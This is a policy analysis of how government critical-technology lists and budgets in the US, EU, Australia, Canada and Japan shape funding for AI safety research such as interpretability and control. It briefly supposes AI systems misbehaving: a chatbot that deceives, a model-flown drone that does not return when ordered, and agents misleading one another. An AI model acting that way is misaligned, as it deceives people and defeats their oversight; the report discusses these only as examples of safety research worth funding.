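A similar problem affects research on how AI agents behave in groups. Joe O'Brien, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, welcomed the Action Plan's proposal for a DARPA programme on interpretability, control and robustness, and said he would also like to see work on multi-agent interactions, especially on subjects that industry neglects. The 2026 CET list includes "Multi-agent systems and swarm intelligence", but this entry covers building faster swarms as well as studying how agents mislead one another.

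### Lists with AI but no safety entry

The European Union, Australia and Canada all list AI without a subfield for safety research. The European Commission's *List of 10 critical technology areas for the EU's economic security* (2023), which is separate from the list for STEP, has four items under AI: high-performance computing; cloud and edge computing; data analytics; and computer vision, language processing and object recognition. An official could count a test for deception in a chatbot as language processing, but that would stretch the term.

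The drone would be much easier to place, because the Commission lists drones under robotics and "Guidance, navigation and control technologies" under connectivity and navigation. The Commission also names safety as a goal in another field, where its list of advanced materials includes those that are "safe and sustainable by design".

The missing safety entry matters less than it would on a funding list, because the European Commission compiled this one to assess risks such as technology leaking to rivals. In the accompanying recommendation, the Commission placed AI among the four areas with the most sensitive and immediate risks. It also described the list as "a living document", so a safety item could still be added. However, advocates would have to argue that leaks of safety research are dangerous, which is awkward because they usually want such research to spread.

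Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources mentions safety in its description of AI, but only as something AI could improve in other industries. Its machine learning example includes neural networks, so the study of internal features could qualify. The drone fits under "Autonomous systems operation technology", an example in another field. The test for deception doesn't obviously fit any of the examples, though the department says they are not exhaustive.

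The Government of Canada has two lists. *Sensitive Technology Research Areas*, from January 2024, has six AI subcategories: chips, computer vision, data science, digital twins (virtual copies of physical objects), machine learning and language processing. The *Sensitive Technology List*, from February 2025, moves chips and computer vision to a section on computing and adds generative AI. The newer list does not replace the older one (Government of Canada, 2025).

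The 2025 list mentions some hazards of AI in its descriptions of the technologies. It says that predictions from data analytics are not always accurate, and that people can use the code-writing ability of language models to exploit vulnerabilities. But it doesn't list research on reducing these hazards.

Canadian safety researchers may be glad of the omission, because these lists are protective, but it doesn't exempt them. Under the Canadian rule, studying internal features could count as machine learning if it aims to produce knowledge that helps people develop the technology. Norton Rose Fulbright's *New sensitive technology list to inform Canada’s national security efforts* notes that most of the examples on the 2025 list are not exhaustive, so it is not always easy to know whether a technology is covered. A safety researcher can therefore face the restrictions on AI in general without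 having a safety entry to cite in a grant application.

### Broad and narrow entries

Safety research is hard to put on a technology list because it is defined by its purpose, while most entries name a method or a product. If an entry names the purpose, as "Safe and/or secure AI" did, almost any applicant can claim to be making AI safer. An entry that names a method, such as interpretability, also covers work that uses the method for other purposes, including making models more capable.

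A broadly worded entry is easier to get onto a list. The 18 organisations behind the 2022 list included the Transportation Department, which could read "Safe and/or secure AI" as covering self-driving cars, and the National Security Agency, which could read it as covering protection against spies. Neither had much reason to object. But the broad wording also meant that both could count work they were already doing under the entry, and an advocate of AI safety research would have trouble showing that any of it didn't belong there.

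A narrow entry is harder to use for other work, but it can exclude useful research and go out of date. If advocates in 2022 had won an entry for "explaining the decisions of image classifiers" (programs that sort pictures into categories), it would not have helped someone who wanted to study deception in chatbots two years later. Some actual entries have been short-lived. Synthetic data was listed only in 2024, and deep learning and reinforcement learning lost their entries in 2026, while the broader subjects of perception and planning have stayed on the list since 2022.

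Broad wording has not made the safety entries last, however. The 2022 wording and both 2024 wordings each lasted one edition. Vocabulary may matter as much as breadth. "Trust" and "responsible use" entered the list under President Biden and left it under President Trump, whose officials were already using "interpretability" and "robustness" in their own documents. One change of administration is weak evidence, but an advocate who wants an entry to last should probably prefer technical terms that neither party associates with the other.

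A list can reduce the problem by giving a general description before any examples. The 2026 list does this with "Techniques to enable next-generation AI systems, such as continual learning". Continual learning means that a system keeps learning after its initial training. If researchers lose interest in it, the rest of the entry will still make sense.

### A specimen entry

An entry for AI safety research in this form might read:

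> Methods for detecting, explaining and correcting unintended behaviour in general-purpose AI models, such as interpretability, behavioural testing and alignment training

The study of internal features qualifies because it explains behaviour. It would qualify even if it offered no remedy, which is important for basic research. The test for deception qualifies because it detects unintended behaviour, whether caused by an attacker or an accident of training, and it does so without requiring an agreed definition of "control".

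The drone project usually does not qualify, because ordinary flight software is not a general-purpose AI model. This does the engineers little harm, since they can use the entry for autonomous systems. The project does qualify if a large vision and language model flies the drone and does not return when ordered. It should qualify in that case, because what the engineers learn about the model may also apply to models unrelated to drones.

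The specimen has weaknesses. It excludes safety work on specialised systems, such as a program that only picks out targets in aerial photographs. It also does not specify whose intentions count. A model that helps a user design a dangerous virus is doing what the user intended, so a test for this behaviour qualifies only if "unintended" means unintended by the developer.

The most serious weakness of the word "unintended" is that it also covers ordinary mistakes. A company that wanted its chatbot to be better at arithmetic could claim to be correcting unintended behaviour. Replacing "unintended" with "harmful" would exclude most of this work, but it might also exclude basic research that is only remotely connected to any particular harm. It would be better to leave the entry alone and address the problem in the solicitation, where the funder could ask applicants which failure they hope to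 prevent and why customers would not already pay them to prevent it.

The specimen would also be harder to get adopted than the present wording, because an agency with a large drone programme gains nothing from it and may prefer an entry that its existing projects already satisfy. Its length is not the obstacle, since the 2026 entry on materials with improved properties also has 20 words. An advocate who met resistance from such an agency could ask to add one word to the current entry, so that it reads "Interpretability, evaluation and control". The test for deception would then qualify under either meaning of "control", but alignment training would still qualify only under the broader one.

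## Tracing a United States listing into the federal budget

OSTP, which issues the CET list, has almost no money to give researchers. The Trump administration requested $7.965 million for the whole office for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, according to the House Science Committee (2026). A grant for interpretability therefore has to come from another agency, such as the National Science Foundation (NSF), DARPA or the standards institute NIST, and OSTP does not control those agencies' budgets.

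### From the memorandum to the grant

The yearly cycle starts with the priorities memorandum, which the directors of OSTP and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sign. The memorandum does not allocate money. Officials may request funds for a subject it omits, but they have to defend the request without White House backing.

Each agency then sends OMB a draft budget, normally in September. The drafts are confidential, so if an agency's leaders drop a subject at this point, outsiders seldom hear about it. OMB revises the drafts, and the president sends the combined budget to Congress with long documents in which the agencies justify their figures. The legal deadline is the first Monday in February, but presidents often miss it. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) came out on 3 April.

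The president's budget is only a proposal, and Congress decides what agencies may spend by passing appropriations. If Congress has not finished by 1 October, it usually passes a stopgap law that keeps agencies running at roughly the previous year's rate. These laws generally forbid agencies to start new programmes, so work on a newly listed subject may have to wait.

Once an agency has its money, its staff write solicitations, researchers send in proposals and reviewers score them. On 21 July 2026, for example, NSF posted *Unlocking Dataset Value for AI-Enabled Scientific Discovery* (2026), a call for scientific datasets that AI systems can use, with applications due by 4 November.

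| Step | Who can stop the money | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities memorandum | The directors of OSTP and OMB | Comes out yearly, lately between July and September |
| Agency request | The agency's leaders | Up to about two months after the memorandum |
| President's budget | OMB and the president | Five to seven months |
| Appropriation | The appropriations committees, either chamber of Congress, or the president by veto | Six to eight months if Congress meets its deadline, and often several more |
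| Solicitation | Programme managers and their superiors | Several months, including about three for writing proposals |
| Award | Reviewers, programme managers and senior officials | About six months at NSF |

If the July 2026 memorandum had told agencies to favour interpretability in fiscal 2028, the president would have proposed the money in early 2027, and Congress might have approved it around the end of that year. If agencies had then solicited proposals in the spring of 2028 with a summer deadline, the first grants would have gone out around the end of 2028, after the election of a new president.

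NSF can respond to a new priority more quickly by using money it already has, because it receives most of its research funding in large sums that it can divide among subjects. NSF's *Dear Colleague Letter* on the Genesis Mission, the administration's programme for using AI in science, invited researchers to send relevant proposals to solicitations that were already open. NSF could do the same for interpretability within weeks. An advocate who looks only for a new budget line could therefore miss an early effect of the list.

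The last step may become harder to pass. The administration has proposed changes that would give appointed officials control of science grants, as Kovac reported in *House passes stopgap bill that pauses changes to federal science grant-making process*. The stopgap law only paused these changes, and AIP reports that approved grants already face extra reviews and delays. An official listing might help a subject get through political review, which could be one of the more valuable things a listing offers, but nobody has tested this yet.

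### A warning in 2024 and an instruction in 2026

The White House had warned against reading the 2024 CET list as a ranking of funding priorities. *White House Tweaks List of Critical and Emerging Technologies* (Ambrose, 2024) describes other uses for the list. An executive order on AI used it to define which foreign experts should have an easier visa process, and the White House chose some of its technologies as a focus for American work in international standards bodies. Visas and standards are therefore probably better places than grants to look first for effects of the 2024 safety entries.

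In the 2026 edition, the White House replaced that warning with an instruction to keep a "dedicated focus" on the listed areas. The change matters because officials can cite the instruction when defending a budget. But it sets no minimum spending level or deadline, and agencies do not have to report how they responded.

The July 2026 memorandum gave a stricter instruction. Kratsios and Vought required every agency with at least $3 billion a year for research to submit an action plan within 90 days, by 19 October. Each plan had to name specific actions, timelines and the offices responsible. The plans cover how agencies award money, for example through grants of five years or more, and exclude questions about the next budget. They could help interpretability researchers who need long grants, but they are not a response to the list.

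### Fiscal 2027, when the memorandum named interpretability

In the September 2025 memorandum, Vought and Kratsios gave interpretability a more prominent place than evaluation. They listed interpretability as an area of emphasis for basic AI research, alongside robustness against attack, new model architectures and methods that need less data. They put evaluation at the end of the paragraph, as an additional priority.

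Six months later, NSF included the "interpretability, control and robustness of AI-based decision-making" among the subjects it planned to support. It also cited the memorandum as a guide for its whole portfolio, but the memorandum may have added little, because NSF's wording is closer to that of the 2025 AI Action Plan, which it cited in the same paragraph.

The phrase is also one item in a long list that includes computer vision, robotics and new hardware, and NSF gave no separate figure for it. NSF was more specific about its National AI Research Institutes, a programme of university research centres, saying that new investments would go to AI for science and to the overlap between AI and quantum research. NSF did not list evaluation among its basic research subjects, but it plans test beds where researchers can evaluate AI systems.

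NSF requested $655.23 million for AI in fiscal 2027. Its earlier budget documents show that it had requested the same amount for fiscal 2026, before the memorandum came out. So the memorandum did not increase the total NSF requested. It could have changed how NSF planned to divide the money, but this would be visible only in figures for individual subjects.

The request was also about a third lower than the $965.18 million in NSF's 2025 spending plan. NSF calls AI a "Frontier Initiative", its label for the fields of highest strategic importance. Zhang (2026), in *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker for NSF*, found that quantum research, the other field with this label, would lose 37 percent. The agency as a whole would lose 54 percent, so priority status seemed to offer some protection. AI's share of NSF's budget would rise from about 11 percent in 2025 to 17 percent, even though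 its funding would fall.

A subject can keep its place in the official text and still receive far fewer grants. Interpretability researchers who apply to NSF's ordinary competitions would be worse off. The directorate for computer science would lose 63 percent of its funding. Across all subjects, NSF expected to award 2,100 research grants, down from 5,800 in 2025, though the average award would be 14 percent larger.

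### Fiscal 2028, when it did not

Kratsios and Vought do not mention the interpretability, steerability, robustness or evaluation of AI systems anywhere in their 14-page memorandum of July 2026. They use "control" only in other contexts, including light, quantum systems, spacecraft and automated experiments, and "evaluation" for matters such as the criteria for access to federal research facilities.

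The priority in AI is the Genesis Mission, which is meant to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. Agencies should fund models trained for particular sciences, datasets for training them, laboratories where AI systems plan and run experiments, and research that uses AI as a scientific instrument.

An agency could still request money for some AI safety research without defying the memorandum, but it would have to describe the work in other terms. The memorandum favours the mathematics of optimisation and control, methods for measuring uncertainty, and robots that operate reliably in real-world settings. It also calls for agencies to increase the share of basic research in their budgets, which would suit work on how neural networks represent ideas.

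An advocate's best argument is probably the memorandum's rule that agencies should favour "work that industry is unlikely to pursue on its own", because companies invest so much in AI. The examples are shared platforms and "pre-competitive" research, which produces results that rival companies can all use before they compete on products. But the rule appears in the passage about AI as a scientific instrument, so an official who reads it strictly could say that it doesn't apply to AI research in general.

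An advocate could avoid this objection by proposing safety research that also serves science. In a chemistry laboratory, for example, an AI system might suggest compounds, direct the robots that test them and write up the results. Researchers could study the model's internal activity to learn whether a reported result comes from the measurements or from a plausible guess that fills a gap in them. If they published the method for every laboratory to use, no single company would recover much of the cost. This interpretability research would also fit the Genesis Mission.

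A sceptical budget official could point out that AI companies already employ interpretability researchers, so advocates need to identify particular work that the companies are leaving undone. Under the memorandum, agencies are supposed to keep "gap maps" of unmet needs and duplicated efforts, and to use them when choosing what to fund. A survey showing which safety problems companies publish on, and which they neglect, would be a useful contribution to such a map.

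In the same memorandum, Kratsios and Vought ask agencies to favour projects that also attract money from industry, charities, states or foreign partners. This is in tension with the previous requirement, because companies are unlikely to share the cost of work they have chosen not to pursue. Charitable foundations are more promising, since several already fund AI safety research, and a proposal with foundation money could satisfy both requirements.

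### Requested and enacted sums

Budget requests are a poor guide to what agencies will receive. The table's NSF total excludes a separate $900 million request for an Antarctic research ship. The NIST figures come from ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*.

| | Requested for 2026 | Enacted for 2026 | Requested for 2027 | Enacted for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
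| NSF, total | $3.9 billion | $8.75 billion | $3.96 billion | No full-year sum yet |
| NSF, AI research | $655 million | NSF decides the amount | $655 million | No full-year sum yet |
| NIST, total | About $833 million | About $1.85 billion | About $800 million | No full-year sum yet |

Congress gave NSF and NIST more than twice what the president had requested for fiscal 2026. In *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*, the Congressional Research Service found that Congress exceeded the request at all five agencies it covered. Congress may well reject the cuts proposed for 2027 too. In *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, Widder (2026) argues that NSF has lost standing in the executive branch over the past 20 years, but that the appropriations committees kept defending it.

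The enacted total doesn't show how much went to AI. In April 2026, halfway through the fiscal year, NSF still listed its AI figure for 2026 as "TBD". It also warned that its AI total may overlap with other categories, so adding its AI and quantum figures may count some grants twice. NITRD, an interagency programme for computing research, has published government-wide totals for AI research in past years, but those totals do not separate out safety research.

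Advocates also should not count an authorisation as funding, because it is a law that permits spending without providing the money. The CHIPS and Science Act authorised $18.9 billion for NSF in fiscal 2027, nearly five times what the president requested. Widder criticises such acts for giving NSF new obligations without the money to meet them. If Congress named interpretability in an authorising law, supporters of the research would still have to persuade the appropriations committees to fund it.

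By early December 2026 Congress had not settled the 2027 budgets of NSF, NIST or DARPA. Smith (2026) reported in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* that all three were running on stopgap funding until 11 December. According to AIP, senators had proposed a modest increase for NSF, unlike the House. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* says the committee supports AI, quantum and weather research at NSF and NIST. This general wording lets the agencies choose which AI subjects to support.

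The deadline will probably move again. On 8 December the House Appropriations Committee announced a new bill that provides full-year money only for Congress itself, military construction and veterans' affairs (*Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open*, 2026). Its text, the *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), would keep other agencies on stopgap funding until 19 March 2027. If the bill passes, the research agencies will spend almost half the fiscal year without a full budget.

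The delay gives advocates more time to seek a sentence about interpretability in the explanatory statement that accompanies the final bill. Agencies usually follow these statements closely because the same committees decide their next budget. A sentence assigning $20 million to interpretability would help researchers in the field more than the present CET entry does.

DARPA's money comes through the defence bill, where a new programme may be safer. Defence research funding rose by 3 percent in fiscal 2026, while NSF's budget fell by 3 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service.

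### AI Forge

AI Forge, a federal programme, already offers grants for almost exactly the subjects in the new CET entries on AI safety and security. DARPA and NSF developed it in response to the Action Plan, which DARPA (2026) quotes in its report on the programme. That report came out in June 2026, two months before the CET list, so the list did not create the programme.

DARPA justifies AI Forge in much the way the July memorandum would require. The agency says the programme will fund basic research that national security needs and will not duplicate commercial work. It hopes this research will reduce the risks enough for AI companies to invest in the same subjects later.

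Only American universities and military academies may apply to AI Forge. In *AI Forge*, DARPA reports nearly 130 responses to its first request for information. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* also appeared on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. The rules are in *About AI Forge*, by GovSignals, which runs the programme's online platform. Each university may submit one proposal per round, so a university with several interpretability groups must choose among them. A governing council invites some teams to present their ideas and selects the winners, who get 12 months to produce results. In the first round, each project could cost up to $1.5 million, not counting cloud computing.

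These terms suit a team whose method is nearly ready to demonstrate. They are less suitable for basic research, for which the July memorandum recommends grants of five years or more. AI Forge has also been slow by the standards of AI research. In late August 2026, 13 months after the Action Plan, 129 institutions were taking part but no projects were under way.

The programme is unlikely to make up for cuts at NSF. The proposed cut to NSF's AI spending, about $310 million, would pay for more than 200 AI Forge projects at the maximum price. Much of the NSF money is unrelated to safety, but even a small part of it would matter to such a small field.

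AI Forge had three research areas in August. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* now lists a fourth, "AI Assurance", a term the White House had just removed from the CET list. DARPA and NSF were free to add it because the list's subfields are only illustrations, but the addition suggests that the people who write solicitations are not taking their vocabulary from the list. The GovSignals page also describes control as keeping authority over AI agents while their goals change and their abilities grow. Research on human oversight would clearly qualify under that definition.

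### Where the effects of the August list could appear

It is too early to say whether the August list has changed any spending. The president's 2027 budget request came out four months earlier, and agencies' drafts for 2028 are still confidential. Several documents due over the next year should give the first evidence.

| Document | When to expect it | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriations for fiscal 2027 | By 11 December 2026, or 19 March 2027 if the House bill passes | Sums or instructions for interpretability in the explanatory statements |
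| Next AI Forge solicitation | Probably early 2027, since new rounds should come about every six months | Any reference to the August strategy, and the number and size of awards |
| President's budget for fiscal 2028 | Due 1 February 2027, though the last one came in April | A separate figure for interpretability, and NSF's AI spending in 2026 |
| Priorities memorandum for fiscal 2029 | Between July and September 2027, on recent form | Whether interpretability returns |
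| Appropriations for fiscal 2028 | Due 1 October 2027 | Whether Congress funds any increase that the president requests |
| AI plan under the August strategy | No date | Named agencies, sums and deadlines for "Interpretability and control" |

The 2028 budget will be an unusually good test of the CET list's influence, because the list includes interpretability and the 2028 memorandum omits it. In fiscal 2027, both the memorandum and the Action Plan favoured interpretability, so either could have caused an increase. If agencies request more for interpretability in 2028, the new memorandum is an unlikely cause and the list becomes a more plausible one. The Action Plan could also explain the increase, especially for money that goes to AI Forge. An agency that cited the list and gave a figure for a new interpretability programme would provide much stronger evidence than one that only repeated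 the phrase.

The AI plan, which OSTP and the National Security Council are to coordinate, could have more influence than the list because it could direct a particular agency to issue a solicitation. In the strategy, the White House warns that artificial general intelligence, or even progress toward it, could bring "fundamentally new opportunities and threats", which gives the plan's drafters a reason to include safety research.

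If the plan appears after the president has sent the 2028 budget to Congress, the earliest requests it can shape are those for fiscal 2029, and that money will not arrive before October 2028. Agencies could act sooner by redirecting funds they already have. According to the strategy, the administration will work with Congress on shifting research money within a budget year, but "Congressional support is essential".

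## What earlier United States lists did to spending

The United States has had critical technology lists since 1980, and some lasted long enough for any effect on spending to occur. There is little evidence that they affected spending, partly because the agencies in charge did not collect the figures that would show it.

### The 1992 survey of defence contractors

The most useful figures are in GAO's *Investment in Critical Technologies* (1992). Congress had ordered the Pentagon to publish a yearly Critical Technologies Plan covering the 20 technologies most important to the superiority of American weapons. Senator Jeff Bingaman asked GAO how much defence contractors were spending on them.

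GAO looked at research that contractors choose to do, not research that the Pentagon orders. The Pentagon supports this work indirectly by letting contractors include it in their overhead costs. GAO also counted the cost of preparing bids, which can involve technical work. Because contractors were free to ignore the plan, their spending was a sensible place to look for its effect.

GAO sent questionnaires to 121 large contractors. The 92 that replied accounted for over 80 percent of the money in the programme. They divided their 1990 spending among the 20 technologies, then estimated how much of the work addressed a specific technical goal in the March 1990 plan. GAO counted only work that addressed a goal, and it excluded one technology, signature control, because its goals were secret. The contractors spent $6.1 billion in total, about $2.9 billion of it on the plan's goals.

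This large overlap does not show that the plan caused any of the spending. Air-breathing propulsion, which includes jet engines, received $516 million, more than any other technology. A company that builds engines for fighter aircraft will do research on engines whether or not they are on a list. The Pentagon listed propulsion because its aircraft depend on it, so contractors and officials could easily have chosen it independently.

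The timing also counts against a large effect. The Pentagon published its first plan in 1989, which left contractors little time to start new projects before their 1990 fiscal years. And spending within the list ranged from $9 million on biotechnology to $516 million on propulsion. Machine intelligence and robotics, the entry closest to today's AI, came 13th of 19 with $83 million. All these technologies had the same official status, so most of the variation must have had other causes, such as the cost of testing engines and the sales contractors expected.

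GAO also asked contractors about a 1990 law that required the Pentagon to encourage them to work on critical technologies, dual-use technologies (those with both military and commercial uses) and environmental research. The contractors predicted how much the law would affect their work in each area.

| Expected effect on the contractor's work | Critical technologies | Dual-use technologies | Environmental research |
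|---|---|---|---|
| Great or very great | 5.4% | 11.5% | 7.4% |
| Moderate | 11.9% | 21.4% | 7.2% |
| Some | 20.6% | 21.3% | 16.0% |
| Little or none | 60.6% | 44.6% | 67.5% |
| Don't know | 1.5% | 1.1% | 1.9% |

The 60.6 percent who expected little or no effect on critical technologies were judging the law, not the plan. Their answer still suggests that official encouragement had little influence on contractors. However, a contractor that already spent half its research money on listed technologies might have expected little effect because it had little left to change. The questionnaire also told contractors to tick "little or no" for any area they did not work in, which makes the law look less effective than it may have been.

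The contractors put about 69 percent of their total spending into near-term product development. They told GAO that they preferred projects with a fairly quick return.

The survey covers only one year, and GAO did not verify the contractors' estimates. GAO would have needed at least comparable figures from before 1989 to find out whether the plan had an effect, but the Pentagon could not supply them. Its database recorded the content, cost and stage of each research project, but not whether the project concerned a critical technology, and it contained no information on bid work.

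GAO recommended that the Pentagon collect this information. Pentagon officials acknowledged that they could modify the database, but the department rejected the recommendation as an unnecessary burden on contractors. GAO pointed out that the contractors had readily answered its questionnaire. GAO wanted the data partly so that the Pentagon could find gaps in private research and direct its own money there. A list used this way could lead officials to spend less on a listed technology that companies already funded well.

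### The 1995 report and federal research

In the third National Critical Technologies Report, the White House tried to match a list of critical technologies to government spending. The report's chapter *Activities Related to Critical Technologies* started with the roughly $70 billion that the government spent on research and development each year. It subtracted about $14 billion for basic research, which has no specific application in mind, and about $26 billion for late-stage military development. It treated the remaining $30 billion as the core of critical technology research. The $30 billion figure is approximate because the White House made exceptions for some basic research in health, computing and engineering.

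So the White House had sorted the budget mainly by stage of research rather than by subject. Nearly all applied research and early development counted as work on critical technologies. The Defense Department was a major contributor in "virtually every area", and the Energy Department was active in all of them. Even the Forest Service's environmental monitoring counted. The White House conceded that the list was too broad for it to describe, or even name, most of the relevant programmes.

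The list is too broad to show the government where to focus research or help it make the most of limited budgets, though the White House said in the report's introduction that it should do both. For example, the list gives an agency no reason to fund wind turbines over diamond coatings for aircraft windshields, or the reverse, because the White House gave both as examples of critical technology work.

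The National Academy of Engineering noticed in 1991 that critical technology reports included little information about how much new money the technologies needed, who should provide it or when.

Some programmes in the 1995 report did have definite budgets. For example, the Pentagon planned to spend $587 million over five years on flat-panel displays. But its research agency had started a programme on advanced displays in 1988, before the Pentagon's first plan and the first national report, so the lists cannot have caused the original decision to fund this research.

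It is also hard to tell from later budgets whether such a broad list affected spending. Knezo (2001), in *Federal Research and Development*, a history for the Congressional Research Service, attributes the budget changes of the 1990s mainly to the end of the Cold War, limits on government spending, later budget surpluses and strong congressional support for medical research. Between fiscal 1993 and 2001, civilian research funding rose 28 percent after inflation, with large increases for medical research and computer science, while the Energy Department's research budget fell.

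The 1995 list included medical technology, computing and energy. Supporters of such lists could cite the first two as evidence that listing works, and sceptics could cite energy as evidence that it doesn't. But these examples don't show what Congress would have spent without the list, and the Energy Department might have lost even more funding without it.

### The 1998 interviews and the end of the reports

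The fourth report replaced the list with RAND's interviews at 39 firms. *New Forces at Work* (Popper, Wagner and Larson, 1998) describes long conversations in which senior executives said which technologies were critical to their business. RAND usually interviewed them one at a time, at their firms.

The executives mentioned software far more often than any other technology, both as an aid to industry and as a bottleneck, according to AIP's *New Forces at Work* (1998). They also named microelectronics and telecommunications, advanced manufacturing, materials, and sensors. But Popper reported that energy, environmental and biological technologies became much more prominent when interviewers asked the executives to answer as technically literate members of the public. A government that relies on companies to identify critical technologies will therefore miss some of what the companies' own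 managers think society needs. Executives would probably give AI safety research more weight when answering as members of the public than when answering for their companies, because its benefits are largely public.

Most executives wanted the government to fund basic and high-risk research, but they agreed less about support for specific areas of development. Many also wanted it to bring companies together early to discuss standards and other shared problems. The researchers found that the government already spent its money in a way fairly close to what firms wanted. As with the 1992 survey, we can infer little about cause from this agreement. Interviews with 39 firms could not establish whether the earlier reports had changed anyone's spending.

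Popper believed the review process faltered because keeping government and industry talking to each other was too hard. He argued that both would value and use the results only if the review became part of their normal work, and that people had tried to arrange this but failed because of practical difficulties. RAND proposed a continuing exchange between government, industry and universities.

The reports may also have lost their political purpose. The National Academies' *Understanding Trends in Science and Technology Critical to US Prosperity* traces the original interest in critical technologies to the unexpected success of Japanese high-technology companies in the 1980s. By 1998, as Popper noted, American industry had dealt with many of the early concerns itself, so the reports would have seemed less urgent than in 1989 even with better meetings.

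Knezo describes what replaced the lists. In January 2001 the National Science and Technology Council released the summary of another RAND report, on the conditions for innovation, including tax credits and intellectual property, and ways to balance research across fields. From 1992 the Pentagon covered the subject of its Critical Technologies Plan in a broader science and technology strategy, and by 2000 it had several documents that set out objectives and plans for military research. These were probably better placed to influence spending than a separate list, although Knezo does not trace any particular sum to them.

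### How the Militarily Critical Technologies List fell out of use

The Militarily Critical Technologies List lasted longer than the national reports, from 1980 until the Pentagon stopped updating it in 2011. Congress had ordered this protective list in 1979 to help officials decide on export licences. The Pentagon later added a companion list of emerging technologies, partly to help its staff plan research.

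Export officials had doubts about the main list almost from the start. In 1982 the Commerce Department considered it too vague for licensing decisions, and in 1996 the Air Force told its staff not to use it for those decisions. GAO's *Defense Technologies* (2006) found that the Pentagon had not updated 9 of the list's 20 sections for ten years. The list still included microprocessors at performance levels that the Commerce Department no longer controlled.

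The Pentagon's procedure for checking updates worked badly. More than a third of the reviewers said they lacked the expertise, and a quarter did not review the lists. The staff in charge took silence as approval.

GAO's findings about the companion list are more relevant to research spending. Officials at the Office of Naval Research had never heard of the list. The Army's research office knew of it but found it too broad and relied on its own experts. DARPA officials said it had limited relevance to their work. The programme that produced both lists had about $2 million a year, while the Army's science and technology budget was about $1.7 billion. Research funders therefore had much better information, as well as more money, than the people writing the lists.

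The same is probably true of AI today, since the specialists behind AI Forge did not need the CET list to learn about interpretability. A listing might matter more in an agency that has money for AI research but few people who know the field.

The Pentagon tried to rescue the main list by doubling the programme's budget to $4 million in fiscal 2007 and updating 15 of the 20 sections in 2009. But funding fell from $4.3 million in fiscal 2011 to $1.4 million in 2012, according to the Department of Defense's *USD (A&T) Critical Technology Support*. GAO's *Protecting Defense Technologies* (2013) reports that officials stopped the updates, took the public version off the internet, and warned on the restricted version that it was no longer intended to support decisions.

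Commerce and State Department officials told GAO that the loss of updates had not impeded their work on exports, but other users missed the updates. Weapons programmes had used the list to decide which components needed protection from tampering. An agency that tracks industrial espionage had used it to classify what foreign spies were after, and planned to write its own replacement. A list can therefore be useful as a common vocabulary even when the officials it was meant for ignore it. GAO's *DOD Critical Technologies* notes that the defence act for fiscal 2019 required a new list of critical programmes and technologies, so Congress seems to have thought the Pentagon still needed one.

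### The case for influence

The lists may have changed what politicians thought the government should pay for. Lewis Branscomb, a scholar of technology policy, wrote in *What's Next for Technology Policy* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003) that enthusiasm for identifying critical technologies had faded but "its legacy has endured", because the government had become more comfortable investing in technology for economic growth.

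An influence of this kind could be large without appearing in any budget document, and it is very hard to separate from other causes. One of Branscomb's main examples of the new approach is the Advanced Technology Program, which shared the cost of risky commercial research with companies. Congress created it in 1988, a year before it ordered the national list.

The lists might also have helped agencies coordinate their work. Under the U.S. Code's *National Critical Technologies Panel*, the president was to start from the national list when choosing technologies for federal strategies, each with its own goals. People involved in the reports said that federal agencies and state and local governments had used them as a basis for policy. But the National Academies concluded that the reports had no apparent formal effect on federal technology policy and led to no large programme across agencies.

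This conclusion relies on a review by Popper and Wagner (2003), *Identifying critical technologies in the United States*. Both had worked on the 1998 report, so they had more reason to overstate the reports' influence than to understate it.

The National Nanotechnology Initiative did involve many agencies, but the National Academies present it as a development separate from the lists. Although the 1995 list included "micro/nanofabrication and machining", as AIP reported at the time, White House discussions about the initiative began around 1998, and nanotechnology was not a focus of that year's report.

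The clearest link between a 1990s list and money is in the U.S. Code. *Defense dual-use critical technology program* lets the defence secretary award grants and contracts for research on dual-use critical technologies. The Code defines a critical technology as either a "defense critical technology" or one on the most recent national list. Being on the national list could therefore help a technology qualify for defence grants, although the definition does not reserve any money for it.

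The Technology Reinvestment Project, which the Clinton administration launched in 1993, was a larger source of money. *Putting Technology to Work for America's Future* gives its budget as $472 million. One award gave $24.5 million for methods of building software from reusable parts, and software was on the 1995 list. However, the White House's *Technology Reinvestment Project* describes the aim as bringing defence and commercial firms together, and the government had good reason to do that after the Cold War even without a list.

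A listing could also affect who did the research. The U.S. Code's *Critical technology partnerships* directed the Energy Department to do certain research on dual-use critical technologies through partnerships between its laboratories and outside organisations. The national list was part of one test for which technologies qualified until Congress removed the reference in 2013.

The defence grant programme still referred to national critical technologies in April 2026, although the last national report on them came out in 1998. The CET list is a separate document, so including interpretability on it does not make interpretability a "national critical technology" for those grants. Advocates who want it to qualify would have to persuade Congress to change the definition.

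## Lists that come with their own money

The CET list has no fund of its own, but some governments have a particular fund that research teams can apply for if their subject is on their government's list. If listings can steer money toward AI safety research, the effect should be easiest to see in these schemes, because the law explicitly links the list to the fund and the agencies that hold the money usually have to account for it.

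Governments tend to announce the largest figure for a fund, so the announced sum can overstate what projects have received. A legislature may authorise one amount and put a smaller one into the fund, and it may then take years for officials to award the money and for projects to spend it.

### Japan's fund and the list written for it

Japan has the best-documented scheme. *Japan's K Program Under Review* (Hamamoto, 2026) cites the text of the Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022, which covers advanced technologies that could endanger the country in any of three ways. Outsiders might misuse the technology, they might misuse information from the research behind it, or Japan might come to depend on foreign suppliers who could cut off access. A Japanese bank that relied on a foreign company to test its AI systems would be an example of the third.

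The government pays for research on such technologies through the K Program, which has ¥500 billion, or roughly $3 billion. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), which mostly funds research, and NEDO, which is closer to industry, hold the money. They may spend it only on technologies named in an official list, the R&D Vision. Two councils of ministers jointly decide the list after consulting academic experts and the ministries concerned. They adopted the first version in September 2022 and a second in August 2023, and partly revised the second in March 2025. According to Hamamoto, the program had covered 51 technologies and selected 121 proposals by January 2026.

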